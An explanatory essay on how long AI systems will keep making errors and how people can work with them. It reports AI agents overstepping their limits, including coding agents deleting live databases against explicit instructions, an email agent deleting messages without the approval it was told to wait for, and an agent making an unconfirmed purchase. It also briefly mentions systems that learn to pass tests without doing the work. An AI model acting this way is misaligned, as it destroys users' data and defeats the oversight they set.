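# How long AI systems will keep making errors, and what people need to work well with them

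## What counts as an error, and what cooperation with a machine involves

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work such as answering questions, writing software or sorting mail, and every system now in use gets some of that work wrong. Developers improve them one version at a time, and people have to work with each version as it is. Some systems only return text, a label or a score. Others, known as agents, use software to run commands, change files, send messages and spend money. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and technical systems perform together, were asking how to work with machines that are usually right before modern AI existed, in areas such as ship navigation and factory controls.

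*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a case that contains most of the difficulties. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online teaching community DataTalks.Club, recounted the events in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He was setting up a second website with Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs code, and wanted it to share cloud infrastructure with the old one. The agent recommended keeping the two separate, but he overruled it to save money. He managed the infrastructure with Terraform, which creates and deletes servers and databases from a written description and records what already exists in a state file. That file was still on his old laptop. Without it, the agent's plan listed about a hundred new components instead of the five or six he expected. He had switched off the prompts that ask for permission, so the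 agent was already creating them when he stopped the run.

Grigorev then told the agent to delete only the new components and leave the live site alone, and it began deleting them one at a time. Meanwhile, he copied an archive from the old laptop, and the agent unpacked the real state file into the working folder without his noticing. When the agent proposed finishing the clean-up with a single "destroy" command, he agreed. The command deleted the live site, its database and the backups attached to it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, the database held two and a half years of records, and Amazon, the cloud provider, helped him restore it within about a day. Grigorev does not blame the agent and does not want to go back to working without one.

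This story raises three questions. Would a later version of the agent have avoided the deletion, or will errors like this continue? While they do, what does cooperation require of the person, the machine and the way the work is set up? And if an agent can still delete the wrong database, are fears of powerful AI premature?

### Error, error rate and reliability

Whether the deletion was a machine error depends on the standard. The agent made no error in running the command, which Grigorev had approved, but it failed badly at following his earlier instruction to leave the live site alone. An error is an output or action that falls short of a stated standard, so someone has to state the standard before anyone can count errors.

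The error rate is the share of a system's outputs or runs that are wrong by that standard. Calculating it requires a denominator, such as the number of tasks, hours or miles, which incident reports seldom include. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use such reports to classify the causes of failure but decline to compute rates from them. Grigorev's case is likewise good evidence of how a failure can happen, but not of how often failures happen.

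Reliability is a broader idea. Pan and colleagues say it concerns whether a system performs its intended function dependably, over a stated period and under stated operating conditions. A claim of reliability therefore needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions and evidence gathered under them. That evidence can go out of date, so somebody has to test the affected parts again when the model, instructions or connected tools change.

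The clause about conditions matters in practice. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend), had an agent called OpenClaw suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, this worked well for weeks on a small trial inbox. Her real inbox, which was far larger, overfilled the agent's working memory, so the software compressed the contents. By her account, the compression dropped her instruction to wait for approval. The agent then deleted hundreds of messages. The trial was sound evidence of how the agent handled a small inbox, but it hadn't tested the agent on a large one.

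Some errors are wrong answers, which have no effect until somebody relies on them. Pan and colleagues' examples include an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and a Deloitte Australia report for the government that contained nonexistent references and an invented court quotation. Other errors are wrong actions, which change something directly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database against explicit instructions, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

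Failures to act are harder to see because they leave no bad output behind. An alarm stays silent, or an agent skips a check or hands a problem to a person too late. But holding back is not always a failure. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or refers the case to a human. They also count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure. The same reasoning may well give a wrong answer on the next case.

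### What an average score leaves out

Developers and testers usually report a system's performance as an average, the percentage of test tasks it completes. Rabanser and colleagues object that two agents can have the same average even if one fails on the same few tasks every time and the other fails at random. Their measure of consistency distinguishes the two. They run each task several times, compute (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, and take the mean over all tasks. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

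Suppose that two agents each complete 80 per cent of their runs on a set of ten tasks. The steady agent always completes the same eight tasks and always fails the other two, so its consistency is 1. The erratic agent has an 80 per cent chance of completing each task, so its consistency is 0.6², or 0.36. A person who works with the steady agent can learn which two tasks to do themselves. The erratic agent can fail on any task, so the person has to check every result. If its runs are independent, it has about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of completing the same task five times in a row.

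Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues adopt from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Robustness is the capacity to keep working when conditions change, which Yue's agent failed to do. Predictability is whether the system's stated confidence matches its results, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how bad the failures are.

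Severity is the most awkward of these to average. To get its safety score, the paper multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the mean severity of the breach, then subtracts the result from 1. A minor breach has a severity of 0.25 and a grave one 1. An agent that commits a minor breach in 4 per cent of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a grave breach in 1 per cent of tasks, though few people would be indifferent between the two. The paper keeps safety out of its overall reliability score because an average hides rare disasters, and it treats any decline in safety as a violation of a separate, hard constraint.

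### Accepting and rejecting a machine's output

The count so far leaves out the person, who decides what to do with each output. There are four possible combinations of output and decision, and all four occurred during Grigorev's afternoon.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | Appropriate reliance: he let the agent delete the duplicate components one by one | Under-reliance: he overruled the advice to keep the two sites apart |
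| **Machine wrong** | Over-reliance: he approved the "destroy" command | Appropriate reliance: he stopped the run that was creating a hundred components |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect, and to accept the first and reject the second. A single decision isn't enough to show that a person has this ability. For example, a person who accepts everything from a machine that is right 95 times in 100 will also be right 95 times in 100, but will have contributed nothing to that accuracy and will have over-relied in the other five cases.

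For the same reason, how often people agree with a machine is a poor measure of how well they use it. Many researchers now ask people to decide first, then show them the machine's advice and let them revise. This procedure shows whether someone who accepts a correct answer was persuaded by it or already held that view, which the four cells don't distinguish. The informative cases are those where the person and the machine initially disagree and one of them is right. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures based on these cases, and a person can do well on one and badly on the other. Relative AI reliance is how far people who began with a wrong answer move to the machine's right one, and relative self-reliance is how far people who began with a right answer keep it against wrong advice.

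Trust is an attitude towards the system, whereas reliance is what the person does. Someone may distrust a system and still have to depend on it, or think highly of it mainly because it tends to agree with them. A questionnaire about trust therefore does not show whether people accept the right outputs. Appropriate reliance also does not guarantee complementarity, which is researchers' term for a person and a system together outperforming either one alone.

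### Three ways to share the work

How much a person's judgement can achieve depends on when they use it. In the simplest arrangement, the machine advises and the person decides. A wrong answer has no effect until somebody accepts it, so the person can in principle catch every error, but must consider every case to do so.

In another arrangement, the machine acts while a person monitors it and can intervene. Grigorev worked this way after he switched off the permission prompts, and he stopped the unwanted run only after it had begun. Monitoring requires attention over long stretches in which nothing happens, and the typical hazard is complacency, watching a dependable machine less closely than one should. The person also needs a way to stop the machine. Yue saw what her agent was doing but could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, according to *The world’s largest tech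 gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026).

The machine can also act alone and leave a person to review the result afterwards. Much software work is moving this way. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that even skilled staff are shifting into a "review role", and that some people have in effect stopped reviewing. Reviewing afterwards saves the most time but leaves the least room for mistakes. A flaw can be hard to find in finished work that looks sound. David Loker of the code-review company CodeRabbit described AI-written code that looked perfectly valid, might have passed a quick check, and would have brought down his company's database. Review also works only if somebody can undo what the machine did. Grigorev discovered the deletion within minutes, but his backups had been deleted along with the database, and he recovered the data only because Amazon had kept a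 copy he didn't know about.

One tool can support all three arrangements, and a user can switch between them in a single session. Claude Code has settings for when the agent must ask before it acts. Some programmers, as Nolan reports, let it decide more on its own to save time. After his accident, Grigorev gave it less freedom. He now reviews each Terraform plan and runs any destructive command himself, so the agent only advises on steps he cannot easily reverse. That seems a sensible place to draw the line, though he may read the plans less carefully after reviewing many of them.

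### Use, misuse and disuse

The standard vocabulary for these choices comes from a 1997 paper by the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions. The word does not imply malice here, though it often does in writing about AI and crime. Disuse is neglecting or under-using automation that could have helped.

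Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, concluded from earlier research that operators often make both mistakes.

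Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and they trace the problem to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm detects 99 per cent of faults and sounds falsely in 1 per cent of healthy cases. In 100,000 checks there will be 100 faults, of which the alarm catches 99, but it will also sound in 999 of the 99,900 healthy cases. About 91 per cent of all alarms are then false, although the device is right 99 per cent of the time, so an operator who starts to ignore it is responding to real experience. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer faults but usually gives more false alarms, so the designer has to choose which error people will live with.

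Misuse and disuse correspond roughly to over-reliance and under-reliance, but they also cover decisions that the four cells leave out, such as switching a machine off, which leaves the operator with no outputs to accept or reject. Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving people with whatever duties the machine does not cover. They argue that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse. If so, the person at the screen is not always to blame for a badly handled output. Nolan describes companies that push engineers to produce more and more code with AI, often without proper oversight, and an engineer in that position has not freely chosen how closely to check.

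### Where opinions divide

Much of the disagreement is about how long people will need to allow for AI errors. The researcher Carlos Gershenson argued in *AI's errors may be impossible to eliminate* (The Conversation, 2025) that errors may be an inescapable consequence of how AI systems work, and that more money and effort are unlikely to change this. The opposing view is that errors are defects of particular versions, and that further development will remove most of them or make them rarer than people's own. A third view, compatible with either, is that flawed machines can still be dangerous, because the harm a machine can do depends on its abilities and what it can access, and a system may be very capable at some tasks while failing at others.

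## The view that machine errors will last and must be designed around

People who expect machine errors to last accept that AI systems improve, but they argue that each improvement leaves some errors behind and that certain errors have causes no new release can remove. Complex systems researcher Carlos Gershenson of Binghamton University has spent 25 years on projects such as coordinating traffic lights and detecting tax evasion. He writes in The Conversation that such systems can work very well but "are never perfect".

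### What each release leaves behind

A developer tests a version, fixes the faults found and releases the next version. Tests mostly reveal common faults, because a rare one rarely appears in a sample. The remaining faults form a long tail of many situations that are each rare but together are not.

Suppose a system has 1,000 separate faults, each of which spoils one task in 100,000, giving an error rate of 1 per cent. A test of 1,000 tasks will turn up about ten failures, nearly all with different causes. If the developer repairs all ten, the error rate falls to 0.99 per cent. Finding half of the faults would take about 69,000 test tasks, and finding half of the rest would take another 69,000. Repairs can also introduce faults, because every answer from a trained model depends on the same large set of learned numbers, and a change that corrects one behaviour can disturb others that worked.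 If one repair in five introduced a fault as common as the one it removed, the developer would lose a fifth of these gains.

This is a good reason to expect errors in the next release and to test again after every change, as Pan and colleagues recommend. It is a weaker reason to expect errors in the distant future, because the calculation assumes that developers repair faults one at a time. Further training can remove a whole family of faults at once, including some that no tester has found, so only measurement can show how fast the tail shrinks.

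### Categories that overlap

Gershenson's own argument does not depend on how developers work. He imagines a model given only the age, weight and height of millions of dogs. It will probably separate Chihuahuas from Great Danes perfectly, but some Alaskan malamutes and Doberman pinschers have the same measurements. No model, however large, can distinguish those dogs by these three numbers alone.

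Gershenson's group began studying the problem in 2021 by trying to predict which students at the National Autonomous University of Mexico would finish a degree on time, using the records of more than half a million of them. The group's best algorithms, including one it developed for this task, were right about 80 per cent of the time. Many students had identical grades, ages and social backgrounds, yet some finished on time and others did not. Gershenson says more data usually brings diminishing returns. A pregnancy or the loss of a job after the first year can also change the outcome, so he expects errors even with records of infinitely many students.

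*The Art of Misclassification* (Franco, Febres and colleagues, 2025), which Gershenson co-wrote, sets out the theory behind this argument. It gives a measure of the best accuracy that any classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) could reach on a given problem. The paper does not include the student records, and Gershenson's article reports the 80 per cent figure without the underlying analysis.

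Let p(a | x) be the probability that a case with features x belongs to category a. The best policy is to guess the likeliest category every time, and for cases with those features the guess is right with probability maxₐ p(a | x). The limit C is the average of this number over all cases:

C = E[maxₐ p(a | x)]

Franco and colleagues derive their measure from entropy, which quantifies uncertainty. In the version they estimate from data, the logarithms cancel and leave this average. Statisticians call 1 − C the Bayes error.

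One of the paper's examples has a single feature x, which takes values from 0 to 1, and two equally common categories. A case belongs to category A with probability x and otherwise to category B. At x = 0.9, a guess of A is right nine times in ten, but at x = 0.5 any guess is right only half the time. Over the whole range, the best possible guesses are right 75 per cent of the time. More data and bigger models cannot raise that figure. When Franco and colleagues trained a large neural network and a much smaller one on this problem, the large one was less accurate even with plenty of data.

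Other researchers have found similar limits. In *Classification at the Accuracy Limit* (2022), Metzner, Schilling and colleagues derived one from the overlap between categories. *Data organization limits the predictability of binary classification* (2024) also gives overlap as the reason no classifier can be right every time on some two-category problems.

The mathematics is sound, but the limit applies only to a particular set of features. A photograph of each dog would separate the malamutes from the Dobermans, and the 75 per cent limit would rise if someone found a second feature that distinguished A from B. Franco and colleagues suggest using their measure to guide the search for more informative features. The student example is harder to improve this way, because some relevant events have not yet happened when the algorithm makes its prediction.

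The limit is also hard to find for real data, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Franco and colleagues estimate them from each case's nearest neighbours in the dataset. The estimated limit approaches 100 per cent if the neighbourhood is too small, and falls to the share of the most common category if the neighbourhood covers the whole dataset. On several real datasets, the trained classifiers were more accurate than the estimated limit. In one dataset of car ratings, six recorded attributes determined each rating exactly and a tiny decision tree could learn the rule, yet the estimated limit was well below the classifiers' accuracy. An 80 per cent ceiling estimated for a real dataset may therefore come from the estimation method and not from the data.

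All these tests used small classifiers, not the large language models behind chatbots and agents. Overlap matters for a language model when the information it has does not determine the right answer. Grigorev's accident included one error of this kind. His agent created duplicate components because it lacked the state file, and a better model with the same files could at most have asked for it. The agent had the file by the time it deleted the live site, so overlap doesn't explain that error, and a better model might well have avoided it.

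### Turing on infallibility

Gershenson also quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing: "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." Gershenson explains that learning is essential to intelligence and that people usually learn from mistakes. The quotation is accurate and comes from Turing's *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer not yet built. But Turing made the remark for a different reason.

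Turing was answering an objection from mathematical logic. For certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to give an answer. The objection was that a mathematician would search for new methods of proof and ought eventually to reach a decision. Turing replied that one could instead let the machine give occasional wrong answers. He pointed out that mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and people readily give them another chance. The theorems do not determine how much intelligence a machine could show if nobody expected it to be infallible.

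Turing's remark therefore means that a machine required never to be wrong will sometimes have no answer. The theorems are about provability and have no bearing on overlapping data. In the same lecture, Turing said he wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and he thought it would need contact with people to adapt to their standards. But he did not claim that machines must make mistakes to learn, so the explanation is Gershenson's own. The lecture does give the view some support in another way, because a designer can replace some wrong answers with silence, but somebody then has to deal with the cases the machine leaves unanswered.

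### From demonstration to deployment

Drawing on the history of technology, the roboticist and company founder Rodney Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026) that people often jump between four time scales and so make badly wrong predictions. He says a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Improvements may then arrive every six months or so, and publicity can spread even faster. But mass adoption typically takes another 20 years or more, even for software, which costs nothing to copy. Technologies that reshaped the world economy needed over 50 years of continuous large-scale use to do so.

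Brooks's software example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. A free version, Linux, followed in 1991, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. He also gives an example from his own career in *Deployment at scale takes decades*. Forty years ago he contributed to a field that is now central to drones and mobile robots, and it took thirty years to start becoming practical.

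Some of these delays come from customers who prefer to wait or do not want to change how they work, and others come from the technology. Brooks writes that making things work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder than getting them to work at first". For example, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* describes how developers show humanoid robots in film-set "homes" with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around. Real homes have steps, clutter and narrow gaps between the furniture. Brooks knows this difficulty first-hand, because one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into such homes. He still called the present a golden age for robotics deployments in a 2025 talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, though its subtitle warned that demonstration videos are not sufficient.

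On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions, and he has publicly scored it every year since. Most of the dates are the earliest year in which he thought something could happen. In mid-2026 he ruled early on seven predictions with dates up to 2028. Five of them follow.

| Prediction made in 2018 | Date | Brooks's verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Right, even if services with remote human operators count |
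| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Right; there is no solid demonstration of even one such task |
| A robot in use that carries a parcel from the vehicle into the house | Not before 2028 | Right; there is no plausible demonstration |
| Electric cars reach 30 per cent of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Right; their share in 2025 was under 8.5 per cent |
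| Private suborbital flights more often than weekly | Not before 2022, but by 2026 | Right about 2022, too optimistic about 2026 |

This record is good, but it is easier to achieve than it looks. A "not before" prediction fails only if the technology arrives early, so it succeeds even if the technology never arrives. Brooks also grades his own predictions, and the results depend on how he defines his terms. In 2018 he predicted that driverless taxis able to pick up and drop off passengers anywhere within a limited area would arrive no earlier than 2032. Waymo's cars already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so some judges might say that this prediction has failed. Brooks does not count them as truly driverless, because staff can send the cars commands remotely and gig workers come out to shut doors that passengers leave open. For the 50-city prediction, he relaxed the definition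 even though this made the prediction easier to disprove. Where he admits he was wrong, he was mostly too optimistic. For example, he thought his predictions about space travel were pessimistic, but now believes they were too optimistic.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a broader version of the case. Kapoor also worked on the reliability measures in the previous section. The essay treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, whose effects will unfold over decades. It distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. A better model can appear in months, but organisations need much longer to change how they work, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share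 of their work directing and supervising AI, and they want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand failures and recover from them.

### How far the argument reaches

A forecast that a technology will be adopted slowly does not imply that it will keep making errors. Electric cars fell short of 30 per cent of US sales for reasons such as lost subsidies and production cuts. One of the two companies offering suborbital flights paused them to concentrate on the Moon. Neither case is evidence of how often machines make mistakes. The connection is closer for driverless cars, and Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, calls the rate of human intervention the key measure of their success. People can also adopt a tool quickly while it still makes serious errors, as many programmers have done with coding agents. If adoption is faster than Brooks predicts, more people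 will be exposed to whatever errors remain.

An error rate that never reaches zero may still be too low to matter. The theory of overlap does not predict whether a developer will end up with a system that is wrong once in five tasks or once in ten million. Gershenson replies that the stakes matter. He wrote his article partly in response to a bill in the US House of Representatives that would allow AI systems to prescribe medicines on their own, where a single error could kill someone. Scale matters too. A service that handles ten million requests a day and gets one in 100,000 wrong makes 100 errors a day.

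It is also hard to prove that errors are rare. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in a million tasks therefore takes about three million tests without a failure, under conditions that match real use. The developer may have to repeat the tests after each new release.

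Gershenson accepts that people make errors too. His limit also applies to them, since a tutor who sees only the student records can do no better than the best possible algorithm. Human supervision helps only if the person has other information or makes different mistakes. A doctor can examine the patient or order another test, but a doctor who only rereads the file that the machine used may add very little. Gershenson says that people and machines working together tend to outperform either alone, a claim that needs evidence from trials. His point about responsibility does not depend on who makes fewer errors. If an AI system misdiagnoses a patient, he writes in The Conversation, it is unclear whether the software developer, the pharmacy, the insurer or somebody else should be held responsible.

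Gershenson concludes that human supervision may always be necessary where health is at stake. His evidence supports the narrower claim that some tasks will keep an appreciable error rate because the necessary information is missing, and that nobody can yet say when errors with other causes will become negligible.

### Designing for failure

That narrower claim is enough for the practical conclusion. The harm to expect from a system's errors is roughly

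number of tasks × error rate × share of errors that nobody catches in time × average harm from an uncaught error

Developers work mainly on the error rate, while the people who deploy a system can catch more of its errors and limit the damage from the rest. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 tasks, gets 1 per cent of them wrong, and causes £1,000 of damage with each error, for a total of £100,000. If checks catch nine errors in ten before they do harm, and limits on the agent's access reduce the damage from each of the others to £100, the total falls to £1,000. The developer would have to cut the error rate to 0.01 per cent to achieve the same result. Real checks may miss the worst errors more often than the trivial ones, so the saving could be smaller. People who expect errors to disappear within a few years have the same reason to protect themselves against the current version as people who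 expect errors to last, although they may not want to pay for permanent arrangements.

Designing for failure means deciding in advance what an error can affect. Separate infrastructure for Grigorev's two sites would have limited the harm, and a backup outside the agent's control would have made the damage easy to reverse.

People also need to see an error while there is still time to act. In his 1947 lecture, Turing proposed that programmers make the Automatic Computing Engine frequently test mathematical identities that ought to hold. If a check failed, the machine would stop and display which one. Many later uses of algorithms have lacked such systematic checks. According to Scientific American, Jesse Ehrenfeld, a past president of the American Medical Association, could not point to any standard for evaluating or monitoring an algorithm's performance once it was in use.

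If machines will keep making errors, someone must be able to correct them. Brooks describes the mobile robots that his company, Robust AI, supplies to warehouses and factories, which anyone nearby can take hold of and redirect. Bystanders have no comparable way to direct a Waymo car, so it may need remote staff to recover safely. The difference in who can step in is real, although Brooks is comparing his own product with a competitor for public attention, and a warehouse is a simpler place than a city street.

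These protections require money and labour. Brooks notes that food-delivery robots still involve at least three people per delivery: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can take over if there is a problem. The arrangement is worthwhile only if the supervision costs less than the labour the robot saves. One operator for fifty robots may be good value, but if each robot needs its own operator, the company still employs as many people as it would with drivers.

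## The view that machine errors are a passing problem

People who regard machine errors as a passing problem argue that a machine is good enough once it errs clearly less often than the person it would replace. They do not claim that errors will reach zero, and they consider zero the wrong standard because the people who would otherwise drive the car or read the scan make mistakes too. Once the machine is good enough, they argue, a human partner adds cost and may even add mistakes.

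### Judging machines by the human error rate

If machines are judged against people, waiting for a better machine can allow harm that the current one would prevent. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. On roads where human drivers injure 1,000 people a year, cars that are 10 per cent safer would prevent 500 injuries over five years if they did all the driving. An early accident could cancel that benefit by turning people against the technology. Brooks recalls that a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless service, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later.

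Simple arithmetic shows how a human partner can add mistakes. Suppose a machine gets 10 cases in 10,000 wrong. A reviewer who catches half of those errors, but also overturns one correct answer in 200, removes 5 errors and adds about 50. The pair makes 55 errors where the machine alone made 10. For a machine with error rate e, review reduces the number of errors only if

share of right outputs overturned < share of errors caught × e / (1 − e)

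The right-hand side shrinks as the machine improves. If the machine had been wrong in 1,000 cases, the same reviewer would have removed 500 errors and added 45. So human review can help with one version of a system and do harm with a later one, even if the reviewer is just as careful. But this calculation counts all errors equally. If the five errors caught would each have killed someone and the fifty added ones each wasted a few minutes, the reviewer is still worth having.

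### Three ways to remove the remaining errors

The most direct remedy is a better model. When engineers correct a driving program, every car in the fleet can receive the fix, whereas human drivers mostly learn from their own mistakes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. Part of that fall may come from a change in reporting rules. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, explains that until 2025 federal regulations made companies report even a scraped undercarriage as a crash. AI agents that work on computers have also improved quickly, judging by their time horizons, the length of task they can complete at a given success rate.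 But a better model cannot supply information that nobody has recorded, and progress is likely to be slower on failures so rare that there are few examples to learn from.

Another remedy is to have a second machine check the first. Suppose a system gets 100 cases in 10,000 wrong and an independent checker catches 90 per cent of the errors. Ten remain, and another such checker would leave one. But if half of the errors have a cause that misleads all the machines, such as an ambiguous instruction, the first checker misses those 50 and leaves 55 errors instead of ten. More checkers of the same kind can't bring the total below 50. Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. A checker is therefore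 more useful if it has different information or works by a different method. It will also raise some false alarms, so somebody has to decide which machine is right when they disagree.

For some tasks, a mechanical test can replace the checker's judgement. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, and a small program verifies each step. The author can be very unreliable, because the program rejects every invalid attempt. Software tests are a similar but weaker check, because they compare the code's results with the expected ones only on chosen inputs.

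An experiment on compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a processor, shows how well formal proof can prevent errors. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, fed randomly generated programs to a range of compilers and found errors in every one. One compiler, CompCert, had a formal proof that much of its translation was correct, and the errors they found in it were in parts the proof did not cover.

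Verification can only show that a system meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong or incomplete. Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, and a program can pass every test and then fail on an input that nobody tried. A system trained to pass tests may also learn to pass them without doing the intended work. For many tasks, such as driving considerately through a crowd, nobody has written a complete specification. But many risky jobs include some steps that a fixed rule can check. A rule against deleting a live database would have blocked the "destroy" command in Grigorev's case, whatever he or the agent believed about it.

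### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars are a good test of this view because they do dangerous work in public, and there are long records of how people do the same work. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco area. Waymo publishes the following comparison.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
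|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over that distance, the benchmark predicts about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo had about three. The gap varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with a predicted 404, and in seven with pedestrians, compared with a predicted 93. They were in 88 rear-end collisions, only 48 per cent fewer than the predicted 169. These counts include crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault.

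The human benchmark comes from police records and estimates of miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because people fail to report an estimated 32 per cent of them to the police. It makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably favours the human drivers. Waymo researchers described the method after 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The company publishes the later figures itself, with data that let others repeat the calculation.

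An independent IIHS study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. It covered crashes from 2021 to 2024, when the cars drove about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in driverless operation, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same places, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. Its advantage was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it did 4 per cent worse than human drivers. Streetsblog NYC's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

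As the Streetsblog headline implies, some critics think the average human driver is too easy to beat, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a 25-million-mile insurance study, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models. Older cars therefore explain little of the gap, though drunk drivers could still explain some of it.

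The comparison also applies only to the conditions in which Waymo operates. None of the five cities gets much snow. Human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., according to *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a Waymo study, but the main comparison cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages. It therefore understates Waymo's advantage if its cars do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, and overstates it if they do a smaller share. The record also covers only Waymo, because no other company publishes the driverless mileage that outsiders would need to calculate its crash rate.

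### Whether remote help should count

Brooks objects to calling Waymo's cars driverless while they depend on remote staff. He writes that people believe the cars request help every few miles. He has taken about two dozen rides. He once stood in front of an empty Waymo that kept trying to squeeze past a lorry with a long load hanging off the back, and he infers that a remote worker eventually turned the car round.

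Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person first. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Stationary cars blocked junctions, and Waymo paused the service. It later said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. Brooks interprets this as removing a safety feature because the company did not have enough people to support it.

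Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote staff answer specific requests from the cars but do not drive them, that the driving software can reject their advice, and that nobody watches the cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 people were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles a week. That is about one person for every 43 cars, and one hour of remote work for every 340 miles. If the cars asked for help every five miles, each worker would have to answer about 68 requests an hour without a break. Brooks's figure is therefore possible only if most requests take less than a minute, as a yes-or-no question might.

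Waymo could settle the matter by publishing how often its remote staff help its cars. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that it asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, for that figure, and all seven refused to give it. Waymo did tell the senator that its staff have never driven a car remotely on US roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

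The objection does not undermine the crash figures, which count what happened on the road however the car reached its decisions. But the figures come from cars supported by remote staff, so they do not show that the cars would be as safe, or would get through a city at all, without that help. The arrangement still uses far less human labour than a taxi driver in every car, and the staff help only when the software requests it.

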